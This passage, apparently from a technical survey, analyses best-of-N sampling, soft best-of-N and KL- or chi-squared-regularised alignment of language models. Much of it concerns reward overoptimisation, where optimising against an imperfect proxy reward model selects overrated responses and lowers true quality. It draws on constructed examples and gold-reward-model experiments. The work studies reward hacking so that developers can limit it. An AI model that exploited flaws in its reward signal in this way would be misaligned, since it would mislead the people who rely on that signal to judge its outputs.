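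Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, compared this with the highest win rate that any policy can reach at the same divergence. A response at percentile u beats a fraction u of the reference policy's responses. Maximising the win rate is therefore the same as maximising expected reward with the percentile as the reward, and the optimum is a tilted distribution with weights proportional to exp(c·u). The constant c plays the part of 1/β. Percentiles are always uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, so the optimum has a fixed formula:

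win rate = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c

KL = c · (win rate) − log[(e^c − 1)/c]

Choosing c to match the divergence of best-of-N gives:

| N | KL (nats) | Best-of-N win rate | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.636 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.835 | 94.12% | 94.13% |

The gap is largest at N = 2, where it is less than one percentage point. It shrinks quickly as N grows because the two weights become more alike. Near u = 1, log u is close to u − 1, so u^(N−1) is close to the exponential tilt exp((N − 1)(u − 1)). A larger N puts more of the probability in this region.

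Gui and colleagues assume that no single response has a substantial probability, but Beirami and colleagues found a similarly small gap for a model with only three responses, whose reference probabilities were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

Not every method that samples responses and selects one achieves a nearly optimal win rate for its divergence. Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-N with rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses until one reaches a fixed reward threshold. If a fraction w of the reference policy's responses reach the threshold, rewind-and-repeat needs 1/w draws on average, diverges by log(1/w) and wins 1 − w/2 of comparisons. At a win rate of two-thirds, it diverges by 0.41 nats, more than twice the 0.19 nats of best-of-2 at the same win rate, because it discards every response below the threshold and ignores differences above it. Rewind-and-repeat uses compute more efficiently,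 though. With 16 draws on average, it wins 96.9 per cent of comparisons, against 94.1 per cent for best-of-16, but it diverges by 2.77 nats instead of 1.84.

Because N must be a whole number, best-of-N cannot produce a divergence between 0 and 0.19 nats. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, filled such gaps with Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-N with N set to 1 plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. Averaging the weights N·u^(N−1) over this distribution gives (μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1)), an exponential tilt multiplied by a slowly changing factor. At every μ, the divergence of Best-of-Poisson is within 0.007 nats of the minimum for its win rate, compared with about 0.02 nats above the minimum for best-of-2.

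Win rate is a useful measure because human comparisons show which of two responses is better but not by how much. Any transformation of the reward that preserves the order of responses therefore fits the comparisons equally well, and both win rate and best-of-N depend only on that order. Sriraman and Block (2026) showed in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-N with a well-chosen N remains optimal for win rate, up to statistical error, even when it selects with an imperfect learned reward.

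Win rate counts every win over the reference policy's response equally, whether the winning answer is slightly clearer or avoids a dangerous mistake. If the sizes of the differences matter and the reward measures them, expected reward is the better criterion.

### Expected reward against KL

With Gaussian rewards, the gain from best-of-N is σ times the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For N = 16 this is 1.77σ, at a divergence of 1.84 nats. The square-root law gives the frontier at the same divergence as σ · √(2 × 1.84), or 1.92σ. The shortfall is similar at other values of N:

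| N | KL (nats) | Gain from best-of-N | Gain on the frontier | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56σ | 0.62σ | 91% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51σ | 2.69σ | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ | 94% |

Best-of-N falls slightly short of the frontier because it narrows the distribution of rewards. The maximum of 16 draws has a standard deviation of only about 0.54σ, whereas tilting leaves it at σ. This narrowing moves the policy further from the reference without raising the average reward.

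In the three-response example, the gap is small and soon disappears. The table uses the true divergence, not the formula:

| N | KL (nats) | Expected reward of best-of-N | Frontier at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.141 | 1.110 | 1.128 |
| 4 | 0.560 | 1.528 | 1.550 |
| 8 | 1.069 | 1.828 | 1.835 |
| 16 | 1.470 | 1.972 | 1.972 |

When there are only three possible responses, best-of-16 returns the best one 97 per cent of the time, so no other policy can do much better.

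For one family of reward distributions there is no gap at all. Best-of-N weights a response by F(r)^(N−1), where F(r) is the fraction of reference responses with a reward of at most r, and tilting weights it by exp(r/β). The two weights are proportional if log F(r) is a straight line:

F(r) = exp((r − b)/s) for r up to b

When rewards have a ceiling, b, and fall short of it by exponentially distributed amounts with mean s, best-of-N is identical to the tilted distribution with β = s/(N − 1) for every N above 1. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, proved that this is the only case of exact agreement when rewards are continuous and have no ties. They also studied a version with d equally likely responses and N of at least 4, where the divergence between the two policies shrinks in proportion to 1/d². With 100 responses and N = 10,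 the divergence is less than 0.0001 nats.

Real rewards have no particular reason to follow this distribution, and best-of-N does badly when they depart from it in the wrong direction. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose reference probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The second response is only slightly better than the first, while the third is far better than both. At N = 4, the divergence is 0.42 nats, and the two policies are:

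| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.086 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.239 |
| Frontier at the same KL | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.318 |

Best-of-4 achieves only about two-thirds of the possible gain. Much of its divergence comes from moving probability from the first response to the second, because it depends only on the order of the rewards, not the distances between them. It comes close to the frontier only when N is about 50, when it usually finds the third response.

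The problem is worst when a few responses have enormous rewards. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, raising the probability of rewards above 10,000 to one in a thousand required a KL divergence of only about 0.01 nats. Best-of-N needs about 100,000 draws to do the same, which gives a divergence of 10.5 nats. This shortfall is serious if the scores are accurate, but it is a useful protection if the extreme scores are errors.

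### Long responses

Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution as responses grow longer. They made the strong assumptions that every token is drawn independently from the same distribution and that a response's reward is the sum of separate rewards for its tokens. For responses of m tokens, they set N = exp(mδ), which corresponds to a budget of δ nats per token. As m increases, the divergence of best-of-N from the tilted distribution with that budget, divided by m, goes to zero.

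This happens because the same quantity determines how rare a high-reward response is and how far a policy must diverge from the reference to average that reward. The chance that a long response of m tokens from the reference policy reaches an average reward of s per token is roughly exp(−m · J(s)), where J(s) is the smallest per-token divergence at which any policy has that average. The best of exp(mδ) draws should then reach the value of s at which J(s) = δ, which is also the highest average reward possible with a divergence of at most δ nats per token. Best-of-N therefore matches the frontier's reward within the same divergence limit, and the previous section showed that any policy that does so must be close to the tilted distribution.

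The agreement holds only in the limit. If tokens are independent under the reference policy, they stay independent under the tilted distribution but not under best-of-N. Yang and colleagues give an example of best-of-2 on two-token responses in which each position has the most rewarding token 33.4 per cent of the time. If the positions were independent, both would have it 11.2 per cent of the time, but both have it only 7.8 per cent of the time. One good token can be enough for a response to win, so best-of-2 often selects responses with only one.

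In October 2026, Balasundaram and Rameshwar removed the assumption that tokens are independent. The same limit holds when each token can depend on a fixed number of earlier tokens, which makes the text a Markov chain, and the reward is a sum of local terms. This is an improvement because a language model with a finite context window is formally a Markov chain. However, the number of possible contexts is so large that ordinary responses may be far too short for the limit to apply. Treating the reward as a sum of local terms also suits a repetition penalty better than a reward model's score for a whole essay.

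Both theorems also require N to grow exponentially with response length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response needs about 22,000 draws and a 500-token response about 70 billion. In practice, N stays fixed as responses get longer. If the reward is a sum of many independent token rewards, the central limit theorem makes its distribution approximately Gaussian, and best-of-16 achieves about 92 per cent of the largest gain possible at the same KL divergence, however long the response is. The theorems are therefore weak evidence that best-of-N is optimal for expected reward at the values of N people use.

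Yang and colleagues also ran numerical tests without long sequences, using randomly generated reference policies and rewards. They compared best-of-N with the tilted distribution with the same KL budget. With more than 1,000 possible responses, the divergence between the two was below 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten responses, it was below 0.5 nats. The 0.01-nat result must depend on the kind of rewards they generated, since for Gaussian rewards best-of-16 is about 0.29 nats from the tilted distribution with the same divergence from the reference.

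### Rewards of 0 or 1

With a verifiable reward, best-of-N lies exactly on the frontier for every prompt and every N if it breaks ties at random. Tilting raises the success rate but, as the previous section showed, does not change the relative probabilities of responses with equal rewards.

Best-of-N has the same effect. It returns an incorrect response only if all N draws are incorrect, so if the reference policy succeeds with probability p, best-of-N succeeds with probability:

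s = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When several draws are correct, a random choice among them follows the reference policy's distribution over correct responses. Likewise, when every draw is incorrect, a random choice follows its distribution over incorrect responses. The tilted distribution is the only policy with success rate s that preserves the relative probabilities within each set.

For example, suppose p = 0.25 and N = 4. All four draws fail with probability 0.75⁴ = 0.316, so the success rate is 68.4 per cent. The divergence is:

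0.684 · ln(0.684/0.25) + 0.316 · ln(0.316/0.75) = 0.41 nats

This divergence is the smallest at which any policy can succeed 68.4 per cent of the time, and it corresponds to β = 0.54. The formula gives 0.64 nats because it assumes distinct rewards, and here there are only two reward values. The discrepancy remains even if every individual response is extremely improbable. As N increases, the formula's value grows without limit, while best-of-N approaches the filtered model, whose divergence is ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

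The divergence depends on how ties are broken. Returning the first correct draw is as good as choosing a correct draw at random, because the order of the draws carries no information about their content. If ties instead go to the shortest response, whether the tied draws are correct or incorrect, and no two draws have exactly the same length, every draw has its own rank and the formula applies again. The success rate is still 68.4 per cent, but the divergence rises from 0.41 to 0.64 nats, and the extra 0.23 nats only make responses shorter.

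Sriraman and Block point out that win rate and expected reward are also equivalent criteria when the reward is 0 or 1. With ties counted as half, the win rate is 1/2 + (s − p)/2, so raising one raises the other.

### Soft best-of-N

For other rewards, a small change to the selection step brings best-of-N arbitrarily close to the tilted distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proposes drawing and scoring N responses as usual, then choosing one at random with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). This avoids sampling from the tilted distribution directly, which is impractical because, as Khalaf and colleagues explain, each choice of the next token would require a sum over every possible continuation.

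If β is close to zero, the method almost always picks the highest-scoring draw, as ordinary best-of-N does. If β is very large, it chooses almost uniformly among the draws, so the result is close to an ordinary sample from the reference policy. As N increases with β fixed, the draws represent the reference policy more accurately, and the distribution of the result approaches the tilted distribution.

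The guarantee is:

KL(tilted distribution‖soft best-of-N) ≤ log(1 + V/N)

V is the variance of exp(reward/β) under the reference policy divided by the square of its mean. In the first three-response example with β = 1, V is 0.75, so 16 draws are enough to come within 0.05 nats of the tilted distribution and 100 to come within 0.01. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and the paper proves no faster rate is possible in general.

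V grows quickly as β falls. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper shows that the divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/N, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. At β = 0.5, 139 draws are enough to bring the divergence below 0.01 nats. At β = 0.1, the bound guarantees this only with about 550,000 draws. The bound may be pessimistic for a particular reward, but a strong tilt depends on responses that the reference policy rarely produces, and a selection rule can choose only from the responses drawn.

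Soft best-of-N is most useful with moderate tilts and uneven rewards, as in the example where best-of-4 achieved only two-thirds of the possible gain. It is less convenient than best-of-N because it uses the sizes of the rewards. The developer has to choose β, and the result changes if the reward model's scale changes.

### The cost of more draws

The divergence of best-of-N grows only as log N, so each additional nat multiplies the number of draws needed per answer by about 2.7. Reaching 5 nats takes about 400 draws, and reaching 10 nats, the target that Ziegler and colleagues set for positive sentiment, takes about 60,000. With Gaussian rewards, going from 16 draws to 1,000 takes more than 60 times the work but raises the gain only from 1.77σ to 3.24σ. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the reference policy, so the two methods can be compared directly only at small divergences.

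Best-of-N needs more draws to achieve the same gain when responses are longer. For the additive rewards in Yang and colleagues' model, good and bad tokens tend to average out in a long response, so the N draws have similar average rewards per token. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses this model, and its results imply that when the length doubles, N must be roughly squared to keep the same gain in average reward.

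Blockwise best-of-N generates N candidates for the next stretch of text, keeps the best and continues from there. According to Beirami and colleagues, selecting more often in this way reaches similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with an N about ten times smaller. However, the reward function has to score unfinished responses and run many more times. Gui and colleagues avoided the repeated sampling by training a model to imitate best-of-N.

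Best-of-N also normally uses the same N on every prompt. This is the right choice for win rate, because percentiles have the same distribution on every prompt and it is therefore best to divide the divergence equally, but it is not the right choice for expected reward. If rewards vary three times as much on half of the prompts as on the other half, equal divergence misses the 12 per cent improvement that the previous section calculated for a common β.

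With 0/1 rewards, best-of-N with a fixed N tilts the reference policy most strongly on the easiest prompts. Best-of-4 multiplies the odds of success by about 4 when the reference policy succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and by more than 1,000 when it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Suppose the reference policy succeeds 50 per cent of the time on half the prompts and 5 per cent of the time on the other half. Best-of-4 then has an average success rate of 56.1 per cent at an average KL divergence of 0.289 nats. Using 3 draws on the easier prompts and 6 on the harder ones raises the success rate to 57.0 per cent and lowers the divergence to 0.285 nats, but it takes an average of 4.5 draws instead of 4. To divide the draws this way, a developer would need to know in advance which prompts were hard.

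## Theory: what changes when the reward is an imperfect proxy

The reward–KL frontier applies to whichever reward a method optimises. If that reward is a proxy, a policy can lie on the frontier for proxy reward and still have a low true reward. A fairer test of a method is how much true reward it loses by optimising the proxy instead of the true reward.

### Regret and coverage

Regret is the shortfall in expected true reward relative to a comparison policy:

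regret = (expected true reward of π*) − (expected true reward of π)

Here π* is a good policy, such as the filtered model, and π is the policy that a method produces using only the proxy. This regret differs from the one in the earlier section on the frontier, where regret meant a shortfall in the penalised objective.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses the regret of methods that sample from the reference policy and score the samples with a proxy reward. It measures the proxy's error by ε², the mean squared difference between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's responses. This is a natural measure because developers train reward models on such responses, but a small ε² still allows large errors on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. For example, an ε² of 0.01 could mean an error of 0.1 on every response, or an error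 of 1 on one response in a hundred and no error on the rest.

Which of these it is matters more when the reference policy gives good responses little probability. The coverage coefficient measures this:

C = average, over responses y drawn from π*, of π*(y)/π_ref(y)

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. A large coverage coefficient means poor coverage, despite the name. For the filtered model, C is 1/p, so it is 10 if the reference succeeds 10 per cent of the time.

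By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy's mean absolute error on responses from π* is at most √(Cε²). With C = 100 and ε² = 0.01, this bound is 1, the full range of a reward between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues proved that, for any method, some true reward and proxy with the same C and ε² give a regret of at least √(Cε²)/4. More sampling cannot remove this loss, because it adds no information about the true reward.

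### Why best-of-N gets worse when N is too large

To show how best-of-N exploits errors in the proxy, Huang and colleagues constructed a prompt with three possible responses. With ε² = 0.01 and C = 10, one version of it is:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.895 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.100 | 1 | 0.776 |
| Overrated | 0.005 | 0 | 1 |

The proxy is right about the poor response, slightly underrates the good one and is completely wrong about the overrated one. Best-of-N returns the overrated response whenever it is among the N draws:

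| N | KL from the reference (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 2.09 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 2.81 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 5.24 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Up to about 30 draws, best-of-N improves mostly because it is more likely to find the good response. After that it has little left to gain, and more draws mainly raise the chance of drawing the response that the proxy overrates.

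The prompt used in the proof depends on the developer's choice of N. On this prompt, the overrated response has probability 1/(2N), so it appears among the N draws about 39 per cent of the time. Because the response is rare, the proxy's error on it can be as large as √N · ε (up to the maximum of 1) without raising the mean squared error above ε². The regret is therefore at least about 0.39 · √N · ε.

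For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the matching guarantee is:

regret ≤ C/N + √(Nε²)

The bound holds once N is somewhat larger than C. The C/N term accounts for the risk that none of the N draws is as good as what π* would produce. The other term accounts for the loss from exploited errors. It arises because best-of-N never multiplies a response's probability by more than N, so its coverage coefficient is at most N. An N of about (C/ε)^(2/3) balances the two terms best and gives a regret of about (Cε²)^(1/3). If Cε² is 0.001, this regret is about 0.1, while the unavoidable loss is of the order of 0.03.

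Best-of-N does better if π* raises no response's probability by a very large factor. If the largest ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) is C_max, then N only needs to be about C_max · log(1/ε), and the regret is on the order of √(C_max · ε²), again ignoring a logarithmic factor. For the filtered model, the ratio is 1/p on every correct response, so C_max equals C and best-of-N with N a few times 1/p is close to optimal.

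For other targets, C_max can be far larger than C. In a harder construction, Huang and colleagues used an infinite list of responses in which the i-th has probability 3/4^i under the reference and 1/2^i under π*. If the ratio stops growing after the twentieth response, C is about 8 but C_max is about a million. A small N misses too many of the rare good responses, while a large N exposes best-of-N to errors in the proxy reward. For every N, some version of this problem gives a regret on the order of ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves about ε. With ε = 0.001, these regrets are roughly 0.01 and 0.001.

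### Does soft best-of-N help?

Soft best-of-N relies less on the single highest score, because it also gives the other draws a chance, which grows with β. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derived upper limits on its regret and on that of ordinary, or hard, best-of-N. With unlimited draws the limits are:

hard: E_max · (√C_true + √C_proxy)

soft: E_β · (√C_true + √C_proxy) + β · log C_true

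E_max is the proxy's largest error on any response. E_β approaches the root-mean-square error when β is large and E_max when β is near zero, and otherwise lies between them. C_true is the coverage coefficient of the policy that always gives the response with the highest true reward, and C_proxy is the equivalent for proxy reward. Soft best-of-N has an extra term because it sometimes returns a response with a lower score. If the proxy has a few very large errors, E_β can be small enough to make the limit for soft best-of-N lower than the limit for best-of-N.

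These bounds do not establish that soft best-of-N has lower regret than hard best-of-N, because the bound for hard best-of-N is loose. With unlimited draws, hard best-of-N always returns the response with the highest proxy reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits its regret to the root-mean-square error times the same sum of square roots. This product is never more than the bound for soft best-of-N.

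On the three-response prompt with unlimited draws, hard best-of-N gets no true reward. Soft best-of-N gets 0.79 at the best β, about 0.155, but hard best-of-N with 30 draws gets 0.82. In this case smoothing protects a developer who has chosen too large an N, but it does not beat a good choice of N.

The experiment by Aminian and colleagues fits this reading. They tested a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on prompts designed to expose safety failures and used another language model's judgement as the true reward. With a weak reward model, hard best-of-N got worse at large N, and smoothing reduced the decline.

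In the version published the following year, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) first convert the true and proxy rewards to percentiles among the reference policy's responses. Without this step, a proxy equal to ten times the true reward would count as badly wrong, even though best-of-N would choose the same responses with either.

### Choosing how hard to optimise

If true reward rises and then falls, a developer needs to find the peak. Khalaf and colleagues proposed HedgeTune, a method for finding it with best-of-N, soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson.

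Best-of-Poisson randomises the number of draws, and varying its one continuous parameter, μ, nearly traces the frontier for percentile reward. With μ = 1, or two draws on average, the returned response has an expected percentile of 0.632 at a divergence of 0.1072 nats. The tilted distribution reaches the same percentile at 0.1070 nats. A developer can therefore try out different strengths of KL-regularised training without training a model for each. This match holds for tilting by percentile, and tilting by raw reward can give quite different results when rewards are unevenly distributed.

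HedgeTune needs a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. The true scores might come from a stronger reward model or a language model that is too expensive to use on every draw. The algorithm converts the proxy scores to percentiles, writes the expected true reward as a function of the method's parameter, and solves for the point where its slope is zero. For soft best-of-N, this is where the true reward and proxy percentile of the returned responses have zero covariance. Stronger optimisation increases the expected true reward as long as returned responses with higher proxy scores still tend to have higher true rewards.

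Khalaf and colleagues justify the search for a single point with a theorem that true reward either changes in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. They state it for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 80th percentiles of proxy reward and for the top 1 per cent, and 0 otherwise. Best-of-N then has an expected true reward of 0.31 at N = 1, 0.42 at N = 3, 0.18 at N = 15 and 0.63 at N = 100. A search that stopped at the first peak would miss the higher reward at N = 100. Plotting the whole curve is safer, and it takes little extra work because the method already requires true scores.

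In one of their tests, the proxy matched the true reward except on the top 5 per cent of 60,000 responses to a single prompt, where the two moved in opposite directions. From about 50 draws onwards, soft best-of-N with a tuned β achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than hard best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on noisy preference labels. Some of these proxies conflicted with the true reward from the start, and for those the reference policy was best.

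### Heavy-tailed errors

In the three-response prompt, the proxy misleads best-of-N only after the policy has moved some distance from the reference. Kwa and colleagues identified a case where even a tiny divergence is enough. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A heavy-tailed reward lets a policy reach a very high score with almost no divergence, as the section on the frontier explained. If the heavy tail comes from the error, that score can come with almost no gain in true reward.

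In the earlier example, the chance of a reward above t was 1/t². Suppose the error now has this tail, and the true reward is independent of it and follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. About one response in 100 million has a proxy reward above 10,000. As before, producing such responses one time in a thousand adds about 0.01 nats of KL divergence and raises expected proxy reward by about 20. But expected true reward rises by less than a millionth, because these responses are of average quality and score highly almost entirely because of error.

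Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing, not that it does harm. At a divergence of 0.01 nats, the square-root law limits the change in true reward to about 0.15 standard deviations in either direction. Serious harm at so small a divergence would require the true reward itself to have a heavy lower tail, as it might if rare responses were disastrous.

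If the error is light-tailed, Mroueh's limit can be applied to the error instead of the reward. It shows that a policy with KL divergence K can raise the average error by at most σ√(2K), where σ describes the spread of the error under the reference policy. Any gain in proxy reward beyond that must be a gain in true reward.

When the error is also independent of the true reward, optimisation still raises true reward, but less efficiently than with a perfect proxy. Suppose the error and the true reward are Ga​ussian, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. At a divergence of 2 nats, the tilted distribution raises proxy reward by 4.47 and true reward by 0.89, whereas a perfect proxy would raise true reward by 2. True reward rises by one-fifth of the gain in proxy reward, however far the policy moves. Kwa and colleagues proved a more general version, in which true reward grows without limit as β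 approaches zero, provided that true reward has no upper bound and that the error and true reward are light-tailed and independent.

The assumption that errors are independent of true reward is the doubtful one. In the three-response prompt the errors never exceed 1, so their tails are very light, yet true reward falls to zero because the largest error is on a bad response. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence explains why others have observed overoptimisation even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

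### How heavy are the tails in practice?

Some rewards cannot have heavy-tailed errors because they are bounded. A verifiable reward of 0 or 1 is bounded already, and developers can bound a reward model's scores by clipping them. But clipping is risky if extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses if its reward were clipped.

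For reward models with unbounded scores, they measured the tails of the scores, which are only indirect evidence about the errors. The scores that a 1.4-billion-parameter model gave to random tokens were close to Gaussian, as were the Starling scores described earlier. But samples of a few tens of thousands are too small to provide evidence about responses with a probability of one in 100 million, which the example above depends on.

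Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under the reference policy was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the reference by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in expected reward. A better search might find a sequence that gains much more reward for much less divergence, but on this evidence heavy tails are a less pressing problem than errors that favour bad responses.

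### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it charges little for a large increase in the probability of a very rare response. Chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ · average, over responses y drawn from π_ref, of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²

The chi-squared divergence χ² equals (C − 1)/2, where C is now the coverage coefficient of π. The average size of the proxy's error under π is therefore at most ε · √(1 + 2χ²), whatever the shape of the error's tail. KL and ε alone give no such bound. For example, suppose a response has a reference probability of one in 100 million and the proxy overrates it by 1,000. This adds only 0.01 to ε². Raising the response's probability to one in a thousand adds 1 to the average error. It increases KL by only about 0.01 nats, but increases the chi-squared divergence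 by about 50.

With a chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy is:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The weight on a response now rises linearly with its proxy reward instead of exponentially. Huang and colleagues' inference-time pessimism samples from this policy without training. It draws N responses, uses their scores to estimate λ, then goes through the draws, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. A larger N makes the sampling more accurate but does not make the selection favour high proxy rewards more strongly, since β alone controls that.

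With β of about ε/√C and about √C/ε draws, the regret is of order √(Cε²), which matches the unavoidable loss. In the three-response prompt, this β is about 0.03 and the resulting policy has a true reward of 0.92, compared with 0.79 for the best KL-tilted distribution. Any β between about 0.009 and 0.095 beats best-of-N with its best N. But if β is below about 0.001, the method always returns the overrated response.

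The protection limits improvement when the proxy is right about rare responses. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, filtering it to only correct solutions gives a KL divergence of 6.9 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 500. The chi-squared optimum also gives zero probability to every response that scores below λ, which can remove variety that the tilted distribution would keep. Chi-squared divergence would be harder to estimate during training too, because a few responses with very large probability ratios can dominate the average.

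The experiments by Huang and colleagues show both the benefit and the cost. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they compared the two methods with a budget of 8,192 draws and four reward models. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, Mistral-7B:

| Reward model | Inference-time pessimism | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | +4% | −12% |
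| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +25% | +22% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +57% | +58% |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +53% | +64% |

Pessimism prevented a loss with the weakest reward model but reduced the gain with the strongest. On one problem Huang and colleagues examined closely, ArmoRM scored at least one correct response above every incorrect one, so a larger N could only help. The comparison also favours pessimism, because they tuned β but kept N at its maximum. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N performed about as well as pessimism. They attribute this to the right-or-wrong scoring of the tasks, for which C and C_max are equal, and expect pessimism to have a larger advantage if the true reward also depended on the reasoning behind each answer.

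## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Theory shows how much damage an imperfect proxy could do, but measuring the damage that actual reward models do requires a score for true quality at every stage of optimisation. Human raters are too expensive, because tracing a single curve takes a very large number of comparisons, so most experiments use a large reward model instead. Its score, called the gold reward, is the true reward by definition. Smaller reward models trained on its labels serve as proxies. Researchers can then optimise a policy against a proxy and compute the gold reward of any response.

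### The gold-model design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for these experiments. They used models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and proceeded in four steps:

1. A reference policy, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, generated pairs of responses to written instructions.
2. The gold model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the earlier InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs. It always preferred the response to which it gave the higher score.
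3. Proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. The rest served as a test set.
4. Best-of-N or PPO optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and the gold model scored the results.

They shifted and scaled the gold reward so that the reference policy's responses had mean 0 and variance 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

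One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-N selected these responses:

| N | Selected response | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
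| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

For a single prompt, proxy reward never falls as N grows, but gold reward rises and falls irregularly. Averaged over many prompts, gold reward follows a smooth curve that rises and then falls.

### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d = √KL, the scale on which the square-root law is a straight line. They found that a different formula fitted each method:

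best-of-N: gold reward = d · (a − b·d)

PPO: gold reward = d · (a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and depend on the proxy. If b is zero, both formulas reduce to a square-root law. The b term describes the loss from overoptimisation, and setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

| | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| KL at the peak | a²/(4b²) | exp(2a/b − 2) |
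| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b · exp(a/b − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the peak KL | 7.4 times the peak KL |

The constants in this example are invented for illustration. For best-of-N with a = 1 and b = 0.2, gold reward peaks at 1.25 when KL is 6.25 nats (about 1,400 draws) and returns to zero at 25 nats. For PPO with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, gold reward peaks at 1.48 when KL is 55 nats and returns to zero at about 400 nats.

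Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then used it to accurately predict the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The PPO formula has weaker support because they chose it after seeing the data, and it cannot be right very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite. A version with a finite slope there extrapolated worse.

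Larger proxies caused less overoptimisation. For best-of-N, both constants changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. For PPO, the fits for all proxies shared the same value of a, and only b changed. PPO's peak is very sensitive to b. If a/b rises from 3 to 4, the peak moves from 55 nats to about 400.

The fall in gold reward also shows that the proxies' errors cannot be independent Gaussian noise, because gold reward would keep rising if they were, as the previous section showed. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, on which its scores no longer track the gold reward. This explanation of the curves is plausible, but Gao and colleagues did not test it directly.

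The size of the policy mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same.

### PPO, best-of-N and the KL penalty

PPO used far more KL than best-of-N, both to reach a given gold reward and to overoptimise. Best-of-N's divergence grows only with log N, whereas PPO's grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing how strongly two methods have optimised. A policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, and those changes also add divergence. A later section examines why gradient training produces such changes.

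PPO and best-of-N look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. PPO at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward then peaked slightly higher. PPO's extra divergence was therefore inefficient in terms of the reward–KL frontier, but it did not make the final policy worse.

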